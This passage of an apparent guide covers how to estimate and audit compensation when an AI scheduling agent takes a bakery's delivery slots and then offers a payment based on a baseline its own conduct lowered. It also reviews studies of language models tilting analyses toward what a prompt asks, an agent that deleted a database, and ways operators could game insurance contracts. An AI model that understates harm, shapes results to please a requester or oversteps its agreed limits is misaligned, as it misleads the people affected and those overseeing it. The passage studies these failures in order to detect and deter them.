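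The regulator, the Electricity Authority, decided on a rerun in August 2021. Its *Authority decides to reset prices to correct 2019 undesirable trading situation* put the saving at about NZ$80 million, though the effect on each company depended on its hedging contracts. Robinson and Sreenivasan (2021), in *Independent assurance review of UTS correction implementation*, then reviewed how the rerun was carried out. The software could calculate prices from any set of offers, but the regulator had to decide separately what the generators would have offered. The Authority's chief executive also said "we can't un-spill water," meaning that some consequences could not be reversed.

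The depot's accountant can divide the work in the same way. Replay estimates when the vans would have left, and comparison data estimate what the bakery would have earned with each departure time:

$$\hat B_t = \sum_d p(d)\,\hat m_t(d).$$

Here $p(d)$ is the share of the substitute reruns that end with departure schedule $d$, and $\hat m_t(d)$ is the bakery's estimated profit in week $t$ under that schedule. The formula assumes that the agent affected profit only through the departure times. If the agent had also sent customers wrong delivery notices, the accountant would have to account for those too.

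The customers can influence the software too. After the move, the bakery had fewer orders and sent out smaller loads. If the accountant uses those recorded loads in the rerun, the agent might give the bakery worse slots because of a drop that the harm itself caused. The rerun should instead use the loads the bakery would have sent without the move, based here on its order volumes from the clean weeks, adjusted for the general fall in trade.

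### An average future or this particular one

Fresh reruns redraw chance events that had nothing to do with the agent. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) explains why this matters for agents that learn from experience, using the example of someone on a planet with three suns and unpredictable heat who shelters a day too late and barely survives. Imagining new weather to judge what would have happened if the person had sheltered earlier would mix luck with the effect of the decision. This can be avoided by keeping the weather that actually occurred and changing only the day the person took shelter.

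Write the outcome as $f(a', u)$, where $u$ stands for all the chance events. Replay with fresh chance events estimates the average

$$\mathbb{E}_{u}\big[f(a', u)\big],$$

while the question about this occasion is

$$\mathbb{E}_{u}\big[f(a', u) \mid \text{what the records show}\big].$$

The second version keeps the chance events that the records reveal and averages only over those that remain unknown. Compensation for a past loss needs this version, because the accountant's rule on later events keeps such events as they happened.

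The accountant used reruns to measure how much this changes the payment. The depot's hosting company has a full backup from the night before the agent first gave away one of the bakery's slots. When the agent acts as it originally did, the reruns match the departure times on the van trackers to within a few minutes. In the substitute reruns, the agent must leave the bakery's slots alone, but the simulated loading bays can still break down. In 10% of these reruns, a bay closes for the last eight weeks and the bakery loses its slot anyway.

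The accountant takes £5,700 a week, the proportional estimate from the comparison bakeries, as the profit with the 5:00 slot. Without the slot, the bakery earns £4,000, as it did after the move. The baseline for those eight weeks is then

$$0.9 \times £5{,}700 + 0.1 \times £4{,}000 = £5{,}530.$$

That would lower the payment by £170 a week, or £1,360 in all. But the depot's maintenance records show that no bay closed during those weeks, so a rerun with a closed bay includes an event that did not happen. When the accountant holds the bays open in every rerun, the bakery always keeps its slot and the baseline returns to £5,700.

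The accountant has to check that the agent's conduct did not prevent a closure. If the bakery's vans would have overloaded an old loading ramp at 5:00, the fact that no breakdown actually happened would be weak evidence about the but-for world. The average would also be better for future losses, since nobody yet knows which bays will close next year.

Some chance events leave no record that could show how they would have turned out without the agent's action. Suppose a café orders bread on 80% of the mornings when the bread arrives early and 50% of those when it arrives late. One morning the bread is late and the café doesn't order. The probability that it would have ordered early bread is 60% if it always orders early bread on mornings when it would order late bread, and 80% if the two decisions are unrelated. It could be as high as 100% if on some mornings the café would order only late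 bread. All three causal models fit the data equally well, so the expected loss on a £50 order could be anything from £30 to £50.

Kim and colleagues can pick any model that fits, because the choice doesn't bias the training they propose, but an auditor valuing one missed order can't. The choice of model matters less over many mornings if the auditor also counts orders that came only because the bread was late, since every model then gives the same average loss of £15 a morning. A claim for 12 weeks of trade is closer to this case than to a single missed order.

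The agent's own choices are harder to hold fixed, because it never actually faced the situations that arise in the rerun. Shah leaves sharing chance events between diverging runs as an unsolved refinement, so an auditor usually has to average over these choices. They matter little at the depot, because the substitute rule keeps the bakery's slots in place whatever else the agent decides.

The accountant can use the reruns to answer any argument that a bay closure would have cost the bakery its slot anyway. The reruns can't show whether the late departures caused the earlier fall in profit, because that depends on the bakery's customers. The accountant goes back to the order book for this, and it shows that the cafés that cut their orders that month were the ones that opened before the later deliveries could reach them. The estimated loss stays at £19,600 for the 12 weeks.

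## Auditing the agent's own counterfactual claim

The accountant estimates the loss at £19,600, but the depot company still stands by its agent's offer of £4,000. Unless the accountant can explain what is wrong with the £4,500 baseline behind that offer, the company can treat the dispute as one estimate against another. An audit of the agent's figure runs in this order:

1. Obtain the data, the code and the instructions the agent worked from, along with any other baselines it calculated.
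2. Reproduce the figure exactly.
3. List every choice in the calculation that could have gone another way.
4. Recompute the loss under the alternatives.
5. Run placebo tests by applying the agent's method to weeks or firms without any harm.
6. Compare the claim with forecasts the agent made for other purposes.

### Reproducing the figure

A written description of a method is often not enough to reproduce its result. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to reproduce 72 coefficients from a 2014 article on immigration and social policy. With the original code, both agents succeeded, apart from one significance marker that the article had misprinted. Without the code, Claude Code matched fewer than 1% of the results exactly, and Codex matched 39.4% at best, though the agents' results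 usually still agreed with the article's on the direction and significance of the effects. Much of the difference came from four decisions that the article did not mention, such as how to treat people who had not stated their income.

*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) gave the same two products the data and code for 221 tasks from 54 papers and concluded that such agents are becoming reliable at rerunning established analyses. An accountant can probably delegate this step to an AI system, but shouldn't ask it to guess at missing code.

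The depot agent's code averages the bakery's profit over the four weeks before the move. The accountant reruns it and gets £4,500. Four weeks is the default in the company's reporting software, the log shows a single calculation, and the agent's instructions don't mention keeping payments low. The accountant therefore has no evidence that the agent searched for a low figure, but the figure could still be wrong.

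### The choice of reference period

The agent's two main choices in its calculation were which weeks to average and whether to adjust for the later fall in trade at the four comparison bakeries. The table gives the loss under each combination for the eight weeks after the move.

| Reference period | Average weekly profit | Loss without adjustment | Loss adjusted in pounds | Loss adjusted in proportion |
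|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last 4 weeks before the move | £4,500 | £4,000 | £2,000 | £2,200 |
| All 12 weeks before the move | £5,500 | £12,000 | £10,000 | £9,800 |
| The 8 clean weeks | £6,000 | £16,000 | £14,000 | £13,600 |

The trade adjustment changes the loss by at most £2,400, while changing the reference period can change it by £12,000. The accountant should therefore spend most of their effort on the reference period.

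The agent's choice fails because the agent itself caused the late departures in those four weeks. It measured the second harm against a baseline that the first harm had already lowered. Suppose a share $q$ of the reference weeks is affected in this way, and each affected week cost the injured party $\delta$. Over $T$ weeks of harm, the payment is then too low by

$$T q \delta.$$

With $T = 8$ and $\delta = £1{,}500$, the agent's choice ($q = 1$) removes £12,000 from the unadjusted loss. Averaging all 12 weeks still removes £4,000, because a third of those weeks are affected.

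The accountant set the departure point from the agreement and the slot history before estimating anything. That rule excluded four bad weeks, and it would have excluded them even if the bakery's profit had risen. This matters because dropping inconvenient data is an easy way to get a desired result, so the depot company could reasonably object that leaving those weeks out is also a choice, and one that suits the bakery.

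Counting how many alternatives support a figure can't replace this kind of reasoning, because an auditor has to remove the indefensible analyses before counting the rest. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) defines the m-value as the probability that another plausible analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. AI agents carry out many analyses to estimate it. Three of the nine losses in the table are £4,000 or less, so if each were equally likely, the agent's offer would have an m-value of one third and look unremarkable. But all three rely on the four affected weeks. Once the accountant strikes out that row, the lowest remaining loss is £9,800.

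### Placebo tests and earlier forecasts

The accountant first tests the agent's rule on the clean weeks, using the first four to predict the last four. The bakery earned about £6,000 a week in both halves, so the rule correctly gives a loss of almost zero. A four-week average therefore works acceptably when nothing has disturbed the weeks it averages.

Next, the accountant applies the rule to a date one month earlier than the agent did. The four preceding weeks give a baseline of £6,000 a week, but the bakery earned £4,500, so the rule gives a loss of £1,500 a week in weeks that the agent treated as normal. The depot company can't easily defend both the rule and the reference period.

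The third test applies the rule to the comparison bakeries, where the true effect is zero. Their average profit fell by £250 a week after the move, so the rule gives a false loss of that size. This also counts against the unadjusted £16,000. But the test is weak with only four firms, because even if the move had done nothing and all five bakeries were equally likely to have a bad spell, the injured one would show the largest fall one time in five.

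The accountant then looks for forecasts that the agent made before anyone discussed compensation. Shortly before the departure point, the agent had forecast every tenant's loads so that the company could order fuel. It assumed that the bakery's vans would leave at 5:00 and carry 96 café orders a week. If profit is £1,000 a week plus £50 an order, as in the earlier regression example, 96 orders imply a weekly profit of £5,800. A baseline of £4,500 would imply only 70 orders.

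The agent had no reason to understate the loads, since a low forecast could have left the company short of fuel. But the agent may have rounded them up for safety, so the accountant uses the forecast only as a rough check and leaves it out of the estimate. The assumed departure time also matters, because if the agent had already planned to give the slots away, a forecast that allowed for this would have included part of the harm.

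### What an agent's behaviour reveals about expected harm

An agent may never have written down a forecast. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how much an outsider could then infer about the harm the agent expected, relative to a default action. They assume that the agent acts on an internal model of the world, and that the model correctly predicts how often each action leads to each result. The outcome $Y$ is 1 if things go well for the person affected and 0 if they go badly. For an action $d$ and a default $d_0$, the expected harm is

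$$\Omega = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\; Y_{d_0} - Y_d\}\big].$$

This is the probability that the default would have gone well and the action badly. Nobody ever sees both outcomes on the same occasion, so the data can only narrow $\Omega$ to a range. If the default goes well with probability $p_0$ and the action with probability $p$, then

$$\max\{0,\; p_0 - p\} \;\le\; \Omega \;\le\; \min\{p_0,\; 1 - p\}.$$

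These limits follow from the paper's definition, but its theorem gives $\max\{0, p + p_0 - 1\}$ and $\min\{p, p_0\}$ instead. Those limits can't be right, because they give a harm of 1 when both actions always go well, and the harm must be 0 in that case.

The café orders bread on 80% of mornings when the bread arrives early and 50% when it arrives late. An agent that knew both rates must have expected late bread to lose an order on 30% to 50% of mornings. Bellot and colleagues also consider agents whose beliefs are only roughly correct. If each rate in the agent's model could be off by 10 percentage points, the range would widen to between 10% and 60%.

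An auditor could use the lower limit against an operator who says its agent could not have expected any harm. But the result depends on the agent having learned how its actions affect the injured party. The depot's agent worked to save fuel and may never have learned how cafés respond to late bread, so its choice of slots is weak evidence of what it expected. The result also concerns the agent's beliefs, whereas the payment depends on the actual loss. The fuel forecast is better evidence at the depot because it includes a number.

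### How far honest analysts disagree

Choices like the reference period can lead to very different answers even when nobody is trying to shift the result. In a 2018 study by Silberzahn and colleagues, 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees gave more red cards to darker-skinned players. According to Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, 20 teams found a significant effect and nine did not. The estimated odds ratios ran from 0.89 to 2.93, which is the difference between slightly lower odds of a red card and nearly triple the odds. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, note that neither the teams' expertise nor their prior beliefs explained the spread. (This Allen did not write the damages guide.)

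Beliefs seem to have mattered more in a later study by Breznau and colleagues, in which 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces support for social policy. Miao and colleagues compared 42 of those teams by their stated views on immigration. The average estimates of the pro- and anti-immigration teams differed by 2.8 percentage points of support for welfare for a one-point rise in the immigrant share. But the teams' conclusions didn't clearly differ with their views. Alizadeh and colleagues report that two of the 24 most anti-immigration teams concluded that the data supported the hypothesis, as did two of 24 teams with middling views.

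None of these teams had a client. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders, after leading some to believe they worked for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought they worked for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, especially on the scoring system that left more to the expert's judgement. The gap may be wider in court, because lawyers can choose experts whose views they already know, which the experiment excluded. The evidence for accountants is only indirect, but estimating a baseline also leaves a lot to judgement.

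### Whether language models choose analyses to suit a request

A single sentence in an operator's instructions can influence its agent, and several groups have tested how much. Bertran and colleagues ran 4,946 analyses with four language models on three data sets, including the one on referees. They fixed the quantity that every run had to estimate and varied the instructions. Some called the hypothesis plausible or implausible, and others told the model to look for supporting results. The share of runs that backed the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the strongest request for support than under the most sceptical instructions, depending on the data set. Merely calling the hypothesis plausible made a modest difference.

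An AI auditor read the full transcripts and rejected 57% of runs under the strongest request, compared with 23% under neutral instructions. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap between the instructions but did not eliminate it.

Alizadeh and colleagues gave the immigration question to Claude Code and Codex, with 20 runs for each agent and prompt. When the prompt asked for the results that best fitted the hypothesis, the number of Claude Code runs supporting it rose from two to 18, while the number for Codex rose only from three to five. Claude Code's estimates hardly changed, but it drew conclusions from them differently, often without stating beforehand what would count as support. Twelve of its 20 plans had no such rule, and at least ten of those 12 runs ended in support. An auditor therefore has to check both the agent's estimates and how it got from them to its conclusion.

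The studies disagree about whether telling an agent what it believes is enough to change its results. Alizadeh and colleagues told agents that they believed immigration reduces support for social policy, and this did not measurably change the agents' estimates or conclusions. Miao and colleagues told agents to hold one of two opposing views and to analyse the data rigorously, without asking for any particular result. On the immigration question, the two groups' estimates differed by 2.0 points, or 72% of the gap between the human teams. A gap of 0.8 points remained after the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real effect.

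Differences in study design may explain much of this disagreement. Each of Miao and colleagues' agents fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and then reported one. The opposing groups of agents got nearly the same results in the first round. The gap grew as they decided what to try next, and again when they picked a final model. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged over everything an agent ran, which would hide the effect of that final choice. The two studies also tested different language models. A compensation offer is closer to the design of Miao and colleagues, because the injured party sees only one figure.

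Reading the final report is a poor way to detect that an operator chose the lowest of many baselines. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of Miao and colleagues' 160 analyses, and panels of three human experts passed 31 of the 40 they checked by majority vote. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so an operator could generate 100 baselines for $168 and send only the lowest. The auditor therefore starts by asking for every baseline the agent calculated.

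Buying a more capable model may not help. Allen and Peterson tested 14 models on invented hospital merger data with a known true effect. The most accurate models under neutral instructions often shifted most when the prompt hinted at a desired answer. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) studied a different task, labeling texts for later statistical tests, and found that larger models led to fewer false conclusions. But it also found that someone who deliberately chose among models and prompts could make almost anything look significant, even using only the best models. So a better model may make fewer unintentional errors and still produce a low figure for an operator who wants one.

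### Fixing the plan in advance

The usual remedy is to write down the analysis plan before seeing the results, as the accountant did with the departure point. The plan has to be detailed to make much difference. Naming the quantity to estimate did not remove the gaps that Miao and colleagues or Bertran and colleagues found. When Bertran and colleagues gave their AI analysts one human team's full specification, the results clustered around that team's estimate, even though the analysts could depart from it when they saw good reason.

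Analysts also run more models than they plan to. In the immigration study, the human teams ran 1.8 times as many as planned, and Claude Code ran 2.6 times as many. Extra checks can be useful, but only if the analyst reports all of them.

An operator can use AI to run an analysis many times in private and then "pre-register" the version it likes. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes committing to a model that does not exist yet, so that nobody can have tried it. For a single claim, the accountant may only need to run the analysis with a model that neither side has used on the data.

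A fixed plan can also lock in a mistake. If the bakery and the depot company had agreed in their original contract to use "the four weeks before any disruption", the accountant would now have to use £4,500. Nobody writing that clause would have expected the agent to disturb those weeks first. A better clause would exclude any week in which the agent had already broken the agreement. But no contract can anticipate everything, so the accountant should be free to depart from the plan after giving both sides a written reason and the result under the original plan. This gives up some protection against bias, but both sides can see the change and challenge it.

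### Claims that the loss would have happened anyway

An operator whose figure fails the audit can still argue that its agent made no difference. Allen and colleagues report that defendants frequently calculate damages this way. In one of their examples, building contractors secretly agree who will win a public contract, and the state seeks compensation for overpaying. The contractors put the damages at zero, arguing that the scheme decided only who won and did not affect the price. An auditor could test this by comparing the price with prices from similar contracts that were bid honestly.

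A defendant may also blame another cause for only part of the loss. In another example from the guide, a worker who smokes falls ill after handling a chemical, and the chemical's producer attributes most of the lost wages to smoking. To support this argument, the producer needs evidence of how much smoking raises the risk of that disease, as well as evidence that the worker smoked.

The US patent case *Grain Processing v. American Maize* (1999) is an example of a successful counterfactual claim. American Maize had sold a food starch product that infringed Grain Processing's patent. It argued that it could have made the product by a non-infringing process, so Grain Processing would not have won American Maize's customers. Although American Maize had not used that process during the period in dispute, the appeals court upheld a decision to deny Grain Processing its lost profits and instead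 award it a 3% royalty on the infringing sales.

The court held that a court may presume an alternative was unavailable if it was not on the market, and that the infringer then has to prove otherwise. American Maize could do so because the materials and know-how had existed throughout. When the courts ruled out its earlier processes, it developed the new one in about two weeks, and its customers noticed no difference.

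This seems a good standard for AI agents too. The operator should have to name the other cause or the lawful alternative, prove with records from before the dispute that it was available, and show how much of the loss would have happened anyway. The operator should bear this burden because its agent's action prevented anyone from observing the alternative. The agent's statement that it would have done something else is weak evidence, since it can easily produce one after the event.

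The depot company now argues that the cafés were about to switch to a cheaper supplier. If price had been the reason, cafés that opened later in the morning should have cut their orders too, but the order book for the first month shows that they didn't. The company also can't produce a quotation or a message from any café that mentions a cheaper supplier, so the accountant rejects the argument.

The company would have had a better defence if the agreement had let it end the bakery's reservation with four weeks' notice, and if it could prove that it would have given notice on the day the agent first gave a slot away. The reservation would then have ended just as the move began, and the company would owe only the £6,000 for the late departures. The agreement has no such clause, so the accountant's estimate stays at £19,600.

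## Designing payments so that the agent reports its baseline truthfully

An accountant charged £3,000 to audit the agent's low baseline. It would have been cheaper to set what the depot company pays by a rule that gave its agent no reason to state a low baseline. Researchers have worked out such rules for demand response, the electricity programmes in which the paper mills inflated their baselines. The rules must be in place before anyone acts, so they come too late for the bakery's claim, but they could govern later slot changes.

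### Self-reported baselines in electricity

Muthirayan, Kalathil and colleagues (2017), in *Mechanism Design for Demand Response Programs*, let customers state their own baselines, then check the statements of most of them. The scheme works as follows:

1. The company running the programme recruits more customers than it needs. Each states how much electricity it will use during the coming peak.
2. The company picks some of them at random and calls on them to cut their use. They earn a reward for every kilowatt-hour (kWh) below their stated baseline.
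3. The other customers carry on as normal. They pay a penalty for every kWh by which they fall short of their stated baseline.

Customers state their baselines before they know whether the company will call on them. Let $a$ be the chance of a call, $r$ the reward per kWh and $e$ the price of electricity, and suppose a customer overstates its baseline by 1 kWh. If the company calls, the customer gains $r$. If not, it owes the penalty, but it can avoid this by using an extra kWh that it doesn't need, at a cost of $e$. As long as the penalty is at least $e$, the overstatement therefore costs the customer $e$, and overstating does not pay when

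$$a r \le (1-a)e, \qquad\text{or}\qquad a \le \frac{e}{r+e}.$$

Understating doesn't pay either, because it reduces the reward after a call and brings nothing otherwise.

In the paper's example, electricity costs $0.15 per kWh and some customers value it at up to $1.30. A customer who gives up a kWh also saves its price, so a reward of $1.15 is enough to persuade all of them. The limit on $a$ is then 0.15/1.30, or about 11.5%. If the company called on 20% of customers, each overstated kWh would earn a customer 23 cents on average and cost 12 cents, so customers would state the highest baseline they could. A larger penalty would not help, because they could still avoid it by wasting power.

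The low limit makes the scheme expensive. To cut demand by 100 kWh with customers who can each give up 5 kWh, the company has to call on 20 customers, so it needs to recruit about 173. The total cost is $1.51 per kWh, compared with a theoretical minimum of $0.71 for schemes of this type. A fuller version also asks customers how much they value electricity, and bases each customer's reward on what the others say so that nobody can raise their own reward. This lowers the cost to $0.84 per kWh.

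These results come from proofs and simulations that assume customers know exactly how much they will use. They also assume that customers value every kWh equally up to that amount and place no value on any more.

### When the baseline is uncertain

Muthirayan, Baeyens and colleagues (2019), in *A Minimal Incentive-based Demand Response Program With Self Reported Baseline Mechanism*, allow for customers who can't predict their use exactly. Customers state only a baseline, and those who receive no call pay for a deviation $x$ in either direction. The penalty is $x^2/(2\lambda)$, so a smaller $\lambda$ makes it harsher. Customers then overstate their baselines by an average of

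$$(d+\lambda)\,\frac{a r}{1-a},$$

where $d$ measures how strongly their use responds to price. The company can shrink the overstatement by calling on customers less often, but then it has to recruit more of them.

In the paper's example, the overstatement is only 0.001 to 0.003 kWh, but it raises the payments by 14% to 22% because the customers are tiny. The same equations imply that a call makes them cut their use by just 0.005 to 0.02 kWh. California's usual method, an adjusted average of past use, does much worse. In the same model, customers who exploited it fully would receive more than twice what they had earned.

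Uncertainty also causes honest customers to pay penalties sometimes, which could discourage them from joining. Muthirayan and colleagues suggest ignoring deviations within a set band. To guarantee that joining is worthwhile, they make the band wide enough to cover a customer's normal variation, but this can increase overstatement of the baseline by up to the band's width.

In *A Two-Stage Mechanism for Demand Response Markets* (Satchidanandan, Roozbehani and Dahleh, 2022), customers first report how likely they are to need various amounts of power the next day, and state an actual baseline only when the time comes. They pay a penalty if the baselines they state deviate from the earlier probabilities. This suits customers who take part day after day, since a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was honest.

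### Withholding the agent's action at random

None of these papers deals with compensation. The illustrative design below adapts their idea to an agent whose operator gains from a low baseline instead of a high one. No one has tested it in practice.

Suppose the depot's agent wants to move the bakery's slot for a week, and a new agreement allows this in return for compensation. The agent first registers a forecast $F$ of what the bakery would earn without the move. A lottery that neither side controls then decides whether the move goes ahead.

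- With probability $a$, the agent moves the slot. The bakery earns $A$, and the depot company pays it $F - A$.
- Otherwise the bakery keeps its slot and earns $B$, which is the baseline itself. If $B$ is higher than $F$, the company pays a penalty of $k$ pounds for every pound of the difference.

The penalty should go to a third party such as a charity. If the bakery received it, the bakery would have a reason to exaggerate its profit in the weeks when it kept its slot.

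Taking £1 off the forecast saves the company £1 with probability $a$ and costs it $k$ pounds with probability $1-a$. Understating does not pay when

$$k \ge \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

If the move goes ahead 90% of the time, $k$ has to be at least 9. Suppose the bakery would earn £5,700 and the agent forecasts £4,500. The company saves £1,200 if the agent moves the slot, an expected gain of £1,080. If the lottery blocks the move, a penalty of £9 for each pound understated costs the company £10,800, an expected loss of £1,080. With any higher penalty, the company would lose money on average by understating. It never gains by overstating, because that only raises the compensation.

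The agent can act far more often here than the electricity company can call on a customer, because the design assumes the depot company can't escape the penalty, whereas an electricity customer can escape it by wasting power.

### What the agent reports when profits vary

The bakery's weekly profit varies for reasons that nobody can foresee, and this changes the best forecast for the company. The expected cost of a forecast, leaving out $A$, which the forecast doesn't affect, is

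$$aF + (1-a)\,k\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\,B-F\}\big].$$

This is lowest when

$$P(B > F) = \frac{a}{(1-a)k}.$$

With $a = 0.9$ and $k = 9$, the right-hand side is 1, so the agent would forecast the worst profit that could occur. A penalty of 9, which is just enough when profit is certain, is therefore useless when profit varies. Doubling it to 18 makes the right-hand side one half, and the agent reports the median, which profit is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. A penalty of 36 would raise the forecast to the level that profit exceeds only a quarter of the time.

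| Chance that the agent acts | Lowest penalty per £1 if profit is certain | Penalty per £1 for a median forecast | Bill at that rate if profit exceeds the forecast by £1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | £1 | £2 | £2,400 |
| 80% | £4 | £8 | £9,600 |
| 90% | £9 | £18 | £21,600 |
| 99% | £99 | £198 | £237,600 |

The median can still be the wrong baseline. If the bakery earned £5,500 in four weeks out of five and £8,000 in the fifth, when it had a large catering order, its average would be £6,000 but its median £5,500. Compensation based on the median would fall short by an average of £500 a week. A penalty that grows with the square of the error, charged whether the forecast is too high or too low, avoids this. If the penalty for an error of $x$ is $cx^2/2$, the company does best by forecasting the average minus $a/((1-a)c)$. The parties know $a$ and $c$ in advance, so they can agree to add this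 amount back.

Honest companies would pay penalties too. If profit follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of £500, a company with a median forecast and a penalty of 18 would pay about £3,600 on average for each week in which the lottery blocked the move, or about £360 a week averaged over all weeks. The contract could refund a flat £360 a week regardless of the agent's forecast. Unlike a tolerance band, a flat refund leaves the reward for honesty unchanged.

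### Where random withholding breaks down

The agent could make a low forecast come true. After losing the lottery, it could send the bakery's vans out late for some other reason, so that profit fell to £4,500 and no penalty was due. This is the depot's equivalent of wasting electricity. If it costs the company $g$ pounds to reduce the bakery's profit by £1, the company will never pay more than $g$ per pound for understating, however large the official penalty. The condition for honesty becomes

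$$a \le \frac{g}{1+g},$$

which is the electricity limit with a reward of 1 and a price of $g$. At 25p per pound, the agent could act at most one time in five. A late van might cost the depot company almost nothing, and then no chance of acting would be low enough. So the design probably needs someone other than the agent to control the bakery's slots whenever the lottery blocks a move.

Withholding also blocks some beneficial moves. If a move would save the depot £2,500 and cost the bakery £1,700, blocking it loses £800 of net benefit. Blocking one such move in ten loses an average of £80 a move. A lower chance of blocking reduces this loss, but the penalties soon become enormous, as the table shows.

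A large penalty does little to deter an operator that can't pay it. Suppose the depot company could pay no more than £10,000. Understating by £1,200 would then have an expected loss of £1,000 and gain of £1,080, so it would be profitable even with an official penalty of 18. To prevent this, the company would have to deposit enough money to cover the penalty before the lottery, which small operators may not be able to do.

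The same difficulties arise in decision markets, where someone pays experts to forecast the results of several options and then picks one. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) explains that the usual payments for accurate forecasts don't ensure honesty here, because only the chosen option produces a result. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) says the standard remedy is to give every option some chance of selection, including those the experts consider worse. Making that chance small makes payments highly variable and worst-case losses large. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) gives construction projects and loans as examples of decisions that are hard to leave to chance.

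Wang and Pfeiffer avoid the lottery by asking the experts to forecast a proxy, an observable quantity that is related to the result but doesn't depend on the decision. For example, the depot's agent could forecast the profits of bakeries at another depot and pay for its errors. This would test its view of general trade without blocking any moves. But it would reveal little about this bakery's own customers, and the agent could forecast the other bakeries honestly while understating this one. Wang and Pfeiffer's experts also have no stake in the decision, whereas the depot company gains from a low baseline.

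A lottery also can't cover the many losses that agents cause by mistake, because the agent has no plan to submit. Replit's agent, for example, deleted a database without planning to. For accidents, the agent could instead register a forecast for every tenant every week, and each week without an accident would test that week's forecasts at no extra cost. If accidents affected 5% of weeks, the minimum penalty would be only 5p per pound, or about 11p for a median forecast. But this works only if the agent can't foresee the harm. An agent that planned to move the bakery next week could forecast honestly until then and understate only that week's forecast.

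These rules put pressure on the operator, and an agent trained only to save fuel may ignore them. The operator would still have a reason to correct the agent if its forecasts kept costing the operator money.

### Splitting a harmful action into small ones

Honest forecasts don't stop an operator from dividing one expensive action into several cheap ones. Chen's insurance design, which charges for each action's extra risk compared with a default fixed in the contract, includes a rule against this. It adds up the agent's exposure, such as the total value of its refunds, within an underwriting boundary. The boundary defines which actions count together, for example all refunds by one company in one month. If $E_t$ is the exposure so far and the next action adds $\Delta E_t$, the charge for that action is

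$$\Phi(E_t + \Delta E_t) - \Phi(E_t),$$

where $\Phi$ is a function that the contract fixes. Each action starts from the exposure at which the previous one ended, so the intermediate terms cancel and the total charge is

$$\Phi(E_T) - \Phi(E_0).$$

The total depends only on where the exposure starts and ends. Suppose $\Phi$ is half of any amount above $100. A single $1,000 refund costs $450. If the agent makes ten $100 refunds instead, the first is free and the other nine cost $50 each, for the same total of $450. If the contract priced each refund separately, all ten would be free.

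Compensation rules could use the same principle. Suppose the depot company had to compensate the bakery only for losses above £500 a week from each slot change. The company would owe £1,500 a week for one change that cost the bakery £2,000 a week, but nothing for four changes that cost £500 a week each. If the £500 applied to the combined loss from all the changes, the company would owe £1,500 a week in both cases.

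Chen's result requires the expected loss to depend only on the total exposure, not on the order or timing of the actions. This may not hold for a bakery, because a café might tolerate eight late deliveries spread over a year but change supplier after eight in a row.

### What the companion paper adds

The rule also applies only within one boundary, such as a single session or company. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* describes a hypothetical operator that pays nothing by splitting ten $100 refunds across ten new sessions or related companies, each with its own $100 allowance. The remedy is to combine all activity under common control and charge half of the total, which is $500 here. The insurer must therefore be able to identify which companies and agents are under common control.

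An unreliable agent can also look cheap to insure. If it garbles an instruction to a tool, the action never happens, and the insurer charges nothing if the contract treats this as a safe outcome. Kimi-K2.5 garbled its instructions in all six runs of a small pilot and about 36% of the time in a larger test. The insurer charged an average of about $7,131 for a successful action. If an action was worth $1,350 to the operator and a failure cost it $500, the operator would lose $5,781 on each success but only $500 on each failure. The paper proposes a fee for each garbled instruction, and in this example a fee of about $5,282 would remove the advantage of failing.

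That result depends on the insurer setting a very cautious charge, about five times the average loss from a destructive action. If the insurer charged $1,350, roughly the actual loss, the operator would break even on a successful action and have no reason to prefer failure. Better estimates of the loss might therefore help as much as the fee.

An operator might also declare a reliable model and use a worse one. The smallest penalty that deters this is

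$$\frac{\text{gain from the false report}}{\text{chance of detection}}.$$

If a false report saves $200 and the insurer detects it 30% of the time, the penalty must be at least $667 to deter it. The minimum penalty for a false forecast is calculated the same way, using the chance that the blocked moves reveal it. If there is no chance of detection, no finite penalty deters lying.

The paper proves that, under all these rules, an operator can't gain from splitting or rerouting actions, choosing the default late, garbling instructions or misstating its model. The proof assumes that the operator keeps the same model throughout and that the insurer has some chance of detecting each profitable false report.

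### What these contracts leave open

An insurer sets its charges using data on how the agent behaves, so an operator that can choose which actions go into that data may be able to lower the charges. The companion paper leaves this problem unsolved and suggests that the insurer collect a separate sample for audit. It also stresses that a contract operators can't exploit does not make the agent safe, since a malicious user could still trick the agent into causing harm.

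These contracts still require someone to estimate a baseline. Refunds are easy to add up because each has a dollar value, but the harm from a slot change has no dollar value until someone estimates what the bakery would have earned otherwise. The charge would also be too low if the agent had already driven away some of the bakery's customers, unless the contract charged for that too.

The accountant suggests rules for the depot's next agreement with the bakery. Moves of a week or longer would still need the bakery's consent, because cafés that switch supplier may not come back, and later weeks would then not provide an undamaged baseline. For one-day changes, the agent would register a forecast and the lottery would block one change in ten. A human dispatcher would control the bakery's slots on those days.

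The bakery earns about £1,000 a day, so the agent could hardly understate its profit by more than that. Understating it by the full £1,000 would bring the depot company an expected gain of £900, but a one-in-ten chance of losing a £10,000 deposit would bring an expected loss of £1,000. The rules would add together the changes made by every agent and company the depot company controls, so it could not reduce what it owed by splitting the work among them.

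## Setting the payment when the baseline remains uncertain

The accountant still has to turn three estimates of the bakery's loss over the 12 weeks into one payment. They are £19,600, £20,000 and £22,000, depending on how the calculation treats the later fall in trade. The agent offered £4,000.

| Payment | If the true loss is £19,600 | If it is £20,000 | If it is £22,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
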